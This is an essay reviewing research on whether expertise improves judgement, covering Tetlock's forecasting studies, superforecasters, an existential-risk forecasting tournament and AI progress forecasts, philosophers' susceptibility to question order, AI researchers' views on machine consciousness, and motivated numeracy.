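Knowledge can be real and still do a forecaster no good if it makes her too confident. Suppose half of the events in question happen. A specialist gives 90% to those she thinks likely and 10% to those she thinks unlikely, and it turns out that 70% of her likely events happen and 30% of her unlikely ones. Murphy's formula gives her a Brier score of

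0.25 + 0.2² − 0.2² = 0.25

which is what someone who knows nothing would get by saying 50% every time. Had she said 70% and 30%, she would have scored 0.21. She could tell the likely events from the unlikely ones, and her overconfidence cancelled the whole benefit.

### Simple rules and the choice of questions

Even the foxes did much worse than formal statistical models. Simple rules, such as predicting no change, also beat the experts. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, still objects to the common summary that experts are terrible forecasters, arguing that other people are worse.

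The results depend a lot on which questions Tetlock asked. He avoided ones that the experts would have found too easy, which is sensible if the aim is to tell good forecasters from bad ones. But the economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book in 2007, complained that it understates how accurate experts are and could lead people to conclude that the average citizen knows as much. An economist can say with near certainty that Switzerland won't have hyperinflation next year. If Tetlock had included hundreds of questions like that, the experts would have looked far better against chance, and probably against the undergraduates too.

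Juslin and colleagues avoided the same difficulty with quiz questions by drawing them at random from a defined population. Nobody can do this with political events, because there is no list of everything that might happen. "Little better than chance" therefore describes how experts do on questions that experts find hard. The comparison between specialists and dilettantes is more reliable because both answered the same questions, though easy questions could still have hidden or revealed a difference between them.

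The choice of questions also affects how well the simple rules do. A rule that predicts no change is hard to beat on things that seldom change, but it is no use in the year a government collapses.

### How the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament on world events. Tetlock and his colleagues entered it with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and trained some of them in forecasting. The volunteers estimated the probabilities of events and revised their estimates as news came in. Each year the researchers named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams.

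Some of that 2% must have been lucky, but the group also had skill. By luck alone, about two in every hundred superforecasters would have reached the top 2% again the next year, and the group as a whole would have fallen back to average. Leech and Yagudin quote a 2017 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who ran the project with Tetlock, reporting that the superforecasters instead became more accurate, although the improvement may owe something to working in good teams.

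Identifying elite forecasters takes a lot of data. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, which compares small elite crowds with larger ones, describes doing so by tracking thousands of forecasters over hundreds of questions and several years, and warns that studies with fewer forecasters may have to set a lower bar for elite status. A "superforecaster" from a smaller contest may just have been lucky that year.

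Superforecasters earn the title by their record and specialists earn theirs by training, so the obvious next step is to compare the two.

### Did they beat the CIA?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified information. A Washington Post columnist reported it in 2013 from a leak. The evidence usually cited for it is an unpublished 2015 study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which compared forecasts from the Good Judgment Project with those from a prediction market for intelligence analysts. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Over 139 questions, the analysts' market had an average error of 0.23 on a version of the Brier score, and the project's best method had 0.15, about 35% lower.

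Leech and Yagudin point out that the Good Judgment Project's best method was a formula that pooled its volunteers' forecasts, not a group of superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, later confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. When the volunteers traded in their own market, they did about as well as the analysts, but the plain average of their forecasts was notably worse.

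The formula mattered because pooling removes error. If people's individual mistakes are unrelated, then

squared error of the average = (shared error)² + (individual error)² / number of people

Suppose everyone's forecast is 5 percentage points too high for some common reason, and each person is typically off by another 20 points for independent reasons. Averaging forecasts reduces the individual errors but not the shared one, so one person will typically miss by about 21 points, the average of ten people by about 8, and the average of a thousand by about 5.

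The project's researchers went further. They gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the pooled forecast towards 0 or 100%. One common way of doing so is

new forecast = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

where *p* is the pooled forecast and *a* is a number above 1. With *a* = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%. The reasoning is that people who hold different pieces of evidence may each be right to stop at 70%, while all the evidence together justifies more. Nobody applied this treatment to the analysts. Leech and Yagudin think it would have closed part of the gap, which seems likely, since the two groups were level when both used markets. The study's authors had also picked the winning method from about twenty after seeing the results, although they replied that several others came within 2% of it.

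It isn't clear that the analysts were forecasting within their specialties. Christian Ruhl, who has written about forecasting for governments, commented on the review that analysts chose which questions to answer, so someone who works on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

Leech and Yagudin looked for every study that compared good forecasters with experts, and found surprisingly few. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. An unpublished extension of that work, the only comparison of a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, gave the forecasters an advantage of about 3%. Leech and Yagudin suspect that an expert with some basic training who is willing to forecast regularly could match the top forecasters, but they give this a probability of only 33%. Institute for Progress' *Can policymakers trust forecasters?*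 draws on much the same few studies. It concludes that the top forecasters are slightly better than experts, and finds no sign of the huge advantage people often report.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of the studies in the review did not include superforecasters, and that combining superforecasters with experts gives the best results. His company sells forecasts, but he is right about the studies. The review shows that the popular claim lacks evidence, but it does not show that superforecasters have no advantage.

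### Social scientists forecasting social change

In 2020 Igor Grossmann and many colleagues asked teams of social scientists to forecast things they study, such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. The researchers gave each team past data and asked for monthly forecasts for the following year. The first tournament drew 86 teams, and a second, six months later, drew 120.

Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) report in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* that the social scientists did no better on average than simple statistical models, such as one that predicts the historical mean, or the pooled forecasts of 802 members of the public. Pooling gave the public a slight advantage over the individual teams of scientists because it cancels most individual errors, but the simple models had no such advantage. A psychologist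 can be right about why people become prejudiced without knowing whether measured prejudice will rise by a given month, and the pandemic made that year unusually hard to predict.

Forecasts were more accurate among scientists who had expertise in the topic, worked across disciplines, used simpler models or relied on past data. Grossmann and colleagues did not assign scientists to these groups, so careful people may have been more likely to fall into them. Still, topic expertise went with better forecasts here, which it hardly did in Tetlock's study. The scientists were predicting the next values of a series they had in front of them, and a specialist may know which fluctuations in it are meaningful. These results don't show that the specialists beat the simple models.

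### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute then compared specialists with superforecasters on questions where the two groups were likely to disagree. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate and pandemics forecast events over the next few years and the chance of disaster by 2100. They worked alone at first and then in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers paid participants for correctly predicting what the others would say.

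"Catastrophe" in the table means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The top two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The AI rows, where the experts are AI specialists, come from the institute's later posts. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

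Selection could explain the gap, so the gap doesn't show how expertise affects judgement. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about human extinction. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. An AI researcher who thinks extinction is a silly topic would be unlikely to spend months discussing it. People who already feared AI may also have become AI specialists for that reason.

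The figures are also fragile, because answers can depend on the format of the question. When the institute asked members of the public about the chance of extinction, the median answer was about 5% among those who answered in percentages and about one in 15 million among those who answered in odds. One of the institute's staff, speaking for himself, expected a smaller gap among experts and superforecasters, because they had thought about the subject or were used to small probabilities. He is probably right, but the institute did not test this.

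In a follow-up project with 22 people, the institute brought together specialists who gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 and sceptics, mainly superforecasters, who gave it 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was expected to close only about one of the 20 percentage points between the two groups.

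### What the first results showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Tetlock's results 20 years earlier were very similar, with specialists and dilettantes equally accurate and undergraduates less so.

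Individual forecasters again failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the rule that continued the trend.

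The two groups were nearly tied overall but differed greatly on AI. The institute calculated the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
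| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so their knowledge helped, but they were still far too confident that progress would be slower. If the four outcomes had been unrelated, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But one burst of progress in AI could produce all four, so it is fairer to count them as a single big miss, which even a well-calibrated forecaster can have.

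On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

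In both subjects, the specialists expected more of the technology than the generalists did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the generalists' where the technology advanced quickly and less accurate where it stalled. This could mean that AI specialists understood their field better than climate specialists understood theirs. But it could equally mean that people who spend their careers on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, as Geoffrey Hinton did in 2016 when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. If so, the AI experts scored better partly because their technology happened to advance quickly. Four AI outcomes and two climate ones are too few to tell which explanation is right.

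People's scores on the 38 short-term questions were practically unrelated to how likely they thought extinction was, whether from AI or anything else. The organisers had hoped these scores would show whose long-term views to trust, but they did not.

### Forecasting AI in 2026

Generalists have since done badly in a much larger test, forecasting AI progress. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

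Todd belongs to LEAP, a panel that polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and strong forecasters every month, as LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* explains. He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He blames part of his error on thinking in the wrong units. A score that rises from 2% to 4% will next reach 8% and then 16% if it keeps doubling, though it is tempting to expect 6%.

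Experts in the field also made very large errors. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd's own forecast had been a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

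Company leaders came out well in Todd's comparison, though they had a commercial reason to predict fast progress and knew about models that nobody outside had seen. When AI progress speeds up, anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate, just as the no-change rule did on the slow-moving questions of the persuasion tournament. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the recent faster trend would last, so he predicted a rate between that trend and the earlier, slower one. His forecast was reasonable but turned out wrong. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so the generalists' caution helped them on some questions.

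Several forecasters have moved their dates for advanced AI much earlier this autumn. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's whole team of human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. In August, the one who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main reason for the change is an estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because AI does some of the research. Also in November, Croxton reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

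It is reasonable for a forecaster to change her date when the evidence changes, and a 50% chance before 2029 left plenty of room for 2027. The ranges people gave in 2022 are a more telling comparison. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster in the persuasion tournament expected advanced AI in 2060 and was 90% sure that it would come between 2035 and 2120. The AI specialists, only nine of whom answered, expected it in 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. If Sentinel's new date is right and "superhuman AI" would also have counted as "advanced AI" in the tournament, the AI will come one year before the start of the specialists' range and seven years before the start of the superforecasters'.

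## Does technical ability improve judgement on philosophical questions?

Researchers can check a forecaster's predictions against what happens, but they can't score anyone's calibration on whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five, or whether a machine could feel pain. Philosophers have argued about such questions for generations without settling them, so there is no list of correct answers. An engineer who is 90% sure that no machine could feel pain may have weighed the evidence well or may be overconfident, and no test can show which.

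Disagreement can reveal overconfidence even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose ten philosophers answer a yes-or-no question, five say yes, five say no, and all ten are 90% sure. Five of them must be wrong, so the group is overconfident by 40 percentage points. The calculation doesn't show which five are wrong. It also assumes that the question has a right answer, which some philosophers deny for moral questions.

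Philosophical questions have no agreed answers to score people against, so researchers assess individuals' judgement indirectly. They check whether someone reasons logically, whether her answers change when only the wording or order of the questions is different, and whether she knows the main arguments. These tests can reveal poor judgement, but they can't show that someone's judgement is good, because a fanatic could pass all of them and still be wrong.

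### Reasoning skill and philosophical training

In 2010 Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found that philosophers outscored other people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that bring a wrong answer to mind. In one, the task is to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. Many people think of 100 minutes, but the answer is five, because each machine makes one widget in that time.

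Philosophy courses may not be the cause of the higher scores. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, found that students in the first week of an introductory course already scored far above the general population on a version of this test. They concluded that there was no good evidence either way on whether studying philosophy improves thinking.

A year later, *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025) used better data, from surveys that 649,511 American students, including 4,843 philosophy majors, had filled in at the start of their first year and the end of their last. Philosophy clearly attracted students with stronger verbal skills. For each standard deviation they scored higher on the verbal part of the SAT, the college entrance exam, students had 57% higher odds of majoring in philosophy, while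 maths scores made no difference.

Prinzing and Vazquez compared final-year results after adjusting for first-year scores, to separate the effect of training from that of selection. Family income and earlier schooling have mostly had their effect by the time a student starts college, so her first-year score should already reflect them.

| Final-year measure | Philosophy majors' lead, in standard deviations | Rank among majors |
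|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (graduate school entrance) | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT (law school entrance, mostly logic) | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | no clear difference | 30th of 57 |
| "Habits of Mind" (self-report) | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| "Pluralistic Orientation" (self-report) | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

A lead of 0.48 means the average philosophy major outscored roughly two-thirds of the other students with the same SAT scores. A second analysis that also controlled for parents' education, household income and political views gave nearly the same results.

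Some selection effect probably remains. Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge that the SAT has no section on logic, so they could not fully control for students who arrived with a talent for it. The SAT is also an imperfect measure of the skills it does test, and two students with the same score may differ in ability because one of them had a bad day. If the abler student is more likely to choose philosophy, her better result four years later will look like an effect of the course. The maths result doesn't rule this out, because students with high maths scores were no more likely to choose philosophy in the first place. Training probably does improve verbal and logical reasoning, but by less than the differences in the table.

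The tests also have answer keys, and they don't measure whether students knew how well they had reasoned. The two self-report scales cover traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, so a student who overrates her own open-mindedness gets a high score.

Skill in logic doesn't always carry over, even to logic puzzles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, mention a 1986 experiment in which 40 hours of lectures on formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on Wason's card problem. Kruger and Dunning's ten-minute lesson did improve performance on the same problem, but it explained how to solve that kind of puzzle.

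People who reason carefully tend towards certain philosophical views. In *Great Minds do not Think Alike*, Byrd studied 1,299 people, some of them philosophers. Those who did better on reflection tests were more likely to prefer atheism to theism, and to accept harming one person to save several. But Byrd could no longer detect most such links after allowing for other differences between people, which weakens the case for treating them as evidence for those views. The paper's title also lists education and personality among the predictors of philosophers' views.

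### What happens when the order changes

Philosophers often test moral principles on imaginary cases. In the most famous, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In another version, someone can stop it only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. People tend to judge the push more harshly. The doctrine of double effect would justify this difference, since it holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect.

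Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed such cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order changed the judgements of all three groups by similar amounts. It also changed which principles the philosophers accepted: 62% of those who saw the switch case first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw the push case first.

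Their 2015 study did not replicate that last result (the figures were 59% and 62%), but it did replicate the order effect on the cases themselves. 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects rated each action from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). People who saw the switch case first rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average, while those who had just read about a more direct killing rated it 4.2. When the switch came first, 24% gave the switch and the push the same rating, compared with 45% when the push came first.

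Schwitzgebel and Cushman could not detect any difference between philosophers and non-philosophers in how much the order of the cases affected their answers, though their samples were large enough to reveal a small one. They made half of the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and asked them to consider how they would respond to other versions of the case. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected their answers just as much. They still spent only about a minute and a half, whereas a philosopher may spend months on a paper about the same case.

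The participants also chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants saw the same options described by how many people would die. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first case they saw described deaths, and 32% did when it described lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

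Averaged over the two wordings, the philosophers chose the gamble about 56% of the time and the certain option about 44%. If one option is right, they chose it at most 56% of the time, whichever option that is, so philosophers who were typically 80% sure of such answers would be overconfident. For the other academics, the maximum is 63%.

The calculation fails if neither option is better. Both save 200 people on average, so someone might reasonably be indifferent and let the wording decide. This defence works less well for the boxcar ratings, because participants could give both actions the same rating. The psychologist David Mandel suggested another defence, that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make their choices rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second case participants saw, but their answers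 there moved towards the ones they had given in the first.

The most relevant finding for self-knowledge is that philosophers who claimed stable opinions or expertise gave no steadier answers than the others. Forty per cent said that they had held a stable opinion on the boxcar problem and the doctrine of double effect before the study, and 20% called themselves experts on the subject. Among the 99 professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two cases the same was 26% in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% for the remaining philosophers. With so few specialists, chance could explain their larger shift.

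Most of the other academics had doctorates and were judging questions outside their subject, and their judgements were as unsteady as the philosophers'. In the 2012 study, people outside universities were about as unsteady, so advanced education seems to offer little protection. Neither study shows whether mathematicians or engineers would do better than historians. The nearest evidence on a technical profession is research from 2014, cited by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to the disease wording than college students were.

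### Are philosophers like chess players?

Until the early 2010s, nearly all experiments on philosophical judgements tested people with no philosophical training. Many philosophers replied that their own judgements would be more reliable, just as mathematicians' judgements are more reliable in mathematics. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, call this the expertise defence.

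According to *(Philosophical) Disagreements are not Rational*, Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues argued in 2010 that expertise in philosophy is unlike expertise in fields such as chess, where experts do judge better. The conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for trusting an expert's intuition support this view. A chess player who misjudges a position loses the game within hours, but a philosopher who misjudges an imaginary case learns at most that some colleagues, who learned from the same books, disagree.

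According to Tobia et al., the expertise defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better. Philosophers may well understand the questions better. *The Expertise Defense and Experimental Philosophy of Free Will* argues that training helps them do so, at least on whether people have free will. But in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) developed a test of expert knowledge of the free will debate and found that extraversion still predicted the experts' judgements, although it is a partly inherited trait with no bearing on whether anyone is free.

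Horvath and Wiegmann's own experiment gives the defence some support. They tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five changes of wording that earlier research had linked to bias. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more readily that he should do it when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. This change had no significant effect on the philosophers, though a change of wording in a disease scenario did.

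That is weak evidence of an advantage for philosophers. Across all five scenarios, the wording affected laypeople somewhat more, but the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. When Schwitzgebel asked about the shark result online, Wiegmann agreed that it would no longer be significant after correcting for the five scenarios tested. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody can tell by reflection alone which biases philosophers escape.

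Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their results surprising. They still expect that the order of the cases would not much sway someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote classic papers on the trolley problem. They may be right, but there are too few such people to test. Criticism of outsiders who take up philosophical questions is better based on philosophers' knowledge of the arguments, because philosophers in general are hardly steadier than outsiders in their reactions to particular cases.

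### AI researchers on whether machines can feel

Technical experts might seem to have an advantage on some philosophical questions. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 American adults about machine consciousness in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and can feel pleasure or pain.

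| Median answer | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI system has subjective experience now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that no AI system ever will | 10% | 25% |
| Confidence in their own forecasts | 51% | 52% |

Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part, but it described the topic just as AI, so people with strong views on consciousness had no special reason to reply.

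The two groups' forecasts were close, and their confidence was almost identical. Knowing how the systems work evidently did not make the researchers more confident about this question, which may reflect good judgement. The groups clearly differed on what AI could do without feeling anything. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think so for any of the abilities on the list.

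Dreksler and colleagues say that the forecasts are more useful for understanding attitudes than for predicting what will happen. One reason is that the answer depends on what consciousness is. If the right kind of information processing is enough for experience, a researcher's knowledge of AI helps her judge when a system will have it. If experience requires a living body, that knowledge hardly matters. Her training doesn't tell her which theory is true, and specialists in consciousness haven't agreed on one. She also can't check her forecast by building the system, because there is no accepted test for whether it feels anything.

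The forecasts nevertheless disagree so widely that most of them can't be good. A group's average Brier score on a single question is

(average forecast − outcome)² + variance of the forecasts

For 2100, the researchers' average forecast was 61%, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Their average score, where lower is better, will therefore be about 0.27 if an AI system with subjective experience exists by then and 0.49 if none does. The public would score 0.31 or 0.46. Answering 50% scores 0.25 in either case, so both groups would do better on average if everyone in them gave that answer, and this is true even if nobody ever discovers whether such a system exists. Which group judges better does depend on that, since the researchers score better than the public if such systems exist and worse if they don't.

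To show that technical skill helps, a study would need questions on which a person's judgement can visibly fail. Researchers could give philosophical cases to engineers and to equally educated people from other fields, none of whom had studied philosophy, and ask after each answer how likely they were to answer the same way a month later. They could then present the cases again in different words and compare the stated likelihoods with how often the answers stayed the same. If the engineers' answers changed less, that would suggest technical skill goes with steadier judgement. If their predictions were more accurate, that would suggest it goes with better self-knowledge. Testing students before and after an engineering degree, much as Prinzing and Vazquez did for philosophy, would help to show whether the training was responsible.

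Some philosophical disputes also involve predictions that can later be checked. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that scientists would identify the brain activity underlying consciousness within 25 years, and in 2023 he conceded. One lost bet is little evidence about neuroscientists' judgement, but researchers could collect a few hundred such predictions from people with and without technical training and score them.

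## How do technical experts judge social and political questions?

Many political arguments are partly about factual questions, such as whether a gun ban reduces crime, and scientific training might help a person answer them. Researchers have mostly studied this indirectly, by comparing members of the public who score high and low on tests of science and arithmetic. The high scorers are not professional scientists or engineers, but they have some of the same skills.

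### Science knowledge and political division

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested the common explanation that people doubt climate change because they know too little science. They measured the science literacy of 1,540 American adults with questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and their numeracy, the ability to use numbers, with 14 word problems. Participants then rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. Those who knew more science or were better with numbers rated the risk slightly lower, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.09 respectively.

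The researchers also asked about people's values. Those who favoured established ranks and little interference from society rated the risk at 3.15 on average, and those who favoured equality and collective responsibility rated it at 7.4. This split was largest among the people who knew the most, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused it. As scores rose, concern fell in the first group (a correlation of −0.12) and rose in the second (0.08). The gap over nuclear power also widened with knowledge.

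These correlations are small. They imply that the gap of 4.25 points is roughly one point wider among people with fairly high scores than among people with fairly low ones. People's values mattered far more than their skill, and greater skill did not bring the two sides closer together.

Kahan and his colleagues think people have good personal reasons to agree with their friends. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but an Oklahoma oil refinery worker who worries about warming may lose the goodwill of his coworkers, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Someone who is good at understanding evidence is also good at finding evidence for her own side. The survey is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because it only shows how opinions and scores are correlated. The rating also mixes facts with values, since two people can expect the same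 warming and disagree about how bad it would be.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern on six issues in the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. The table shows on which issues the gap between liberals and conservatives was clearly wider among people with more of each kind of education.

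| Issue | General education | Science education | Science test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | wider | wider | wider |
| Big Bang | wider | wider | no clear difference |
| Human evolution | wider | wider | wider |
| Climate change | no clear difference | wider | wider |
| Nanotechnology | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Genetically modified food | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |

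On evolution, each step towards the conservative end of the scale lowered the odds that someone accepted the science, and lowered them by a further 24% among people with a science education. The climate results are less reliable than the others because only 141 people answered all the relevant questions. People with higher science scores were still more likely overall to accept the Big Bang, evolution and the scientific view of nanotechnology.

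Genetically modified food is also controversial, but Americans do not divide over it by party or religion, and their disagreement did not widen with education. Education therefore seems to go with wider disagreement only on issues where a person's opinion has come to show which side they belong to.

Drummond and Fischhoff offer two explanations. Educated people may be better at defending what they already want to believe, as Kahan suggested, or education may make people more confident than their knowledge justifies, so they take more extreme positions. The second explanation has some support, because earlier studies found the same widening of opinion among people who merely thought they knew a lot of science. Similarly, in the overclaiming experiments, feeling like an expert was enough to make people claim knowledge they lacked.

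### The skin cream and the gun ban

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment to test whether skilled people use their skill to protect their opinions, which a survey can't show. They gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what the results showed. In one version, the study tested a new cream for skin rashes.

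| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to have done harm, because 75% of the people who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. It looks good at first because 223, the number of users who got better, is the biggest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers, but the rows were cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns were cities where crime fell or rose. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some people, so that the right answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban worked.

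Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. More numerate people did better on the skin cream question, and three-quarters of the most numerate tenth got it right. Only 57% of the most numerate tenth got the gun ban question right. That tenth is about 110 people, roughly 55 for each question, and chance alone would produce a gap that large between the two questions about one time in 20.

The main finding was that liberals read the gun tables correctly more often when the data showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives did so more often when the data showed that it increased crime. Among people with low numeracy, those whose politics fit the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics conflicted with it. Among people with high numeracy, the difference was 45 points.

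Kahan and his colleagues call this motivated numeracy. If a numerate liberal glances at the table and the ban seems to have worked, she stops there. If it seems to have failed, she looks again, works out the percentages and discovers that it worked after all. A less numerate liberal also wants to look again but can't do the sum. The evidence for the theory's central claim was always thin. The extra 20 points among numerate people had a margin of error of 16 points either way.

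Other researchers have mostly failed to replicate this finding. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one successful replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. Kahan had blamed such failures on small or unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro's team used a representative panel of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had agreed was adequate. The study covered five issues, including guns, taxes and illegal immigration.

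People were 9 points more likely to read a table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people also did better, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, politics shifted the answers of the less numerate half by 19 points and those of the more numerate half by 2, though this difference could have been due to chance.

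Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, had similar results with 746 Western Europeans and tables about immigration. They say they reproduced the effect but found no extra polarisation among numerate people. The bias towards one's own side has held up, but the idea that numeracy makes it worse mostly hasn't.

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, found no motivated numeracy among 1,000 Americans when they sorted them by political identity, but did find it when they sorted them by their earlier beliefs about gun control. Stagnaro's team had also looked at earlier beliefs and found no such effect. The Stagnaro study deserves more weight because it was larger and more representative, whereas Yu and Opfer recruited through an online job site and their participants did no better than chance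 overall.

The bias may depend partly on how hard the calculation is. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, showed people in Britain tables about whether Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. Instructions for working out the percentages hardly reduced the bias, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it a lot. Many people seem to skip the calculation and answer from what they already believe. An engineer who calculates percentages automatically might avoid that mistake, but one small table can't settle most political questions, and she would still have to choose which studies to trust.

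### Telling true news from false

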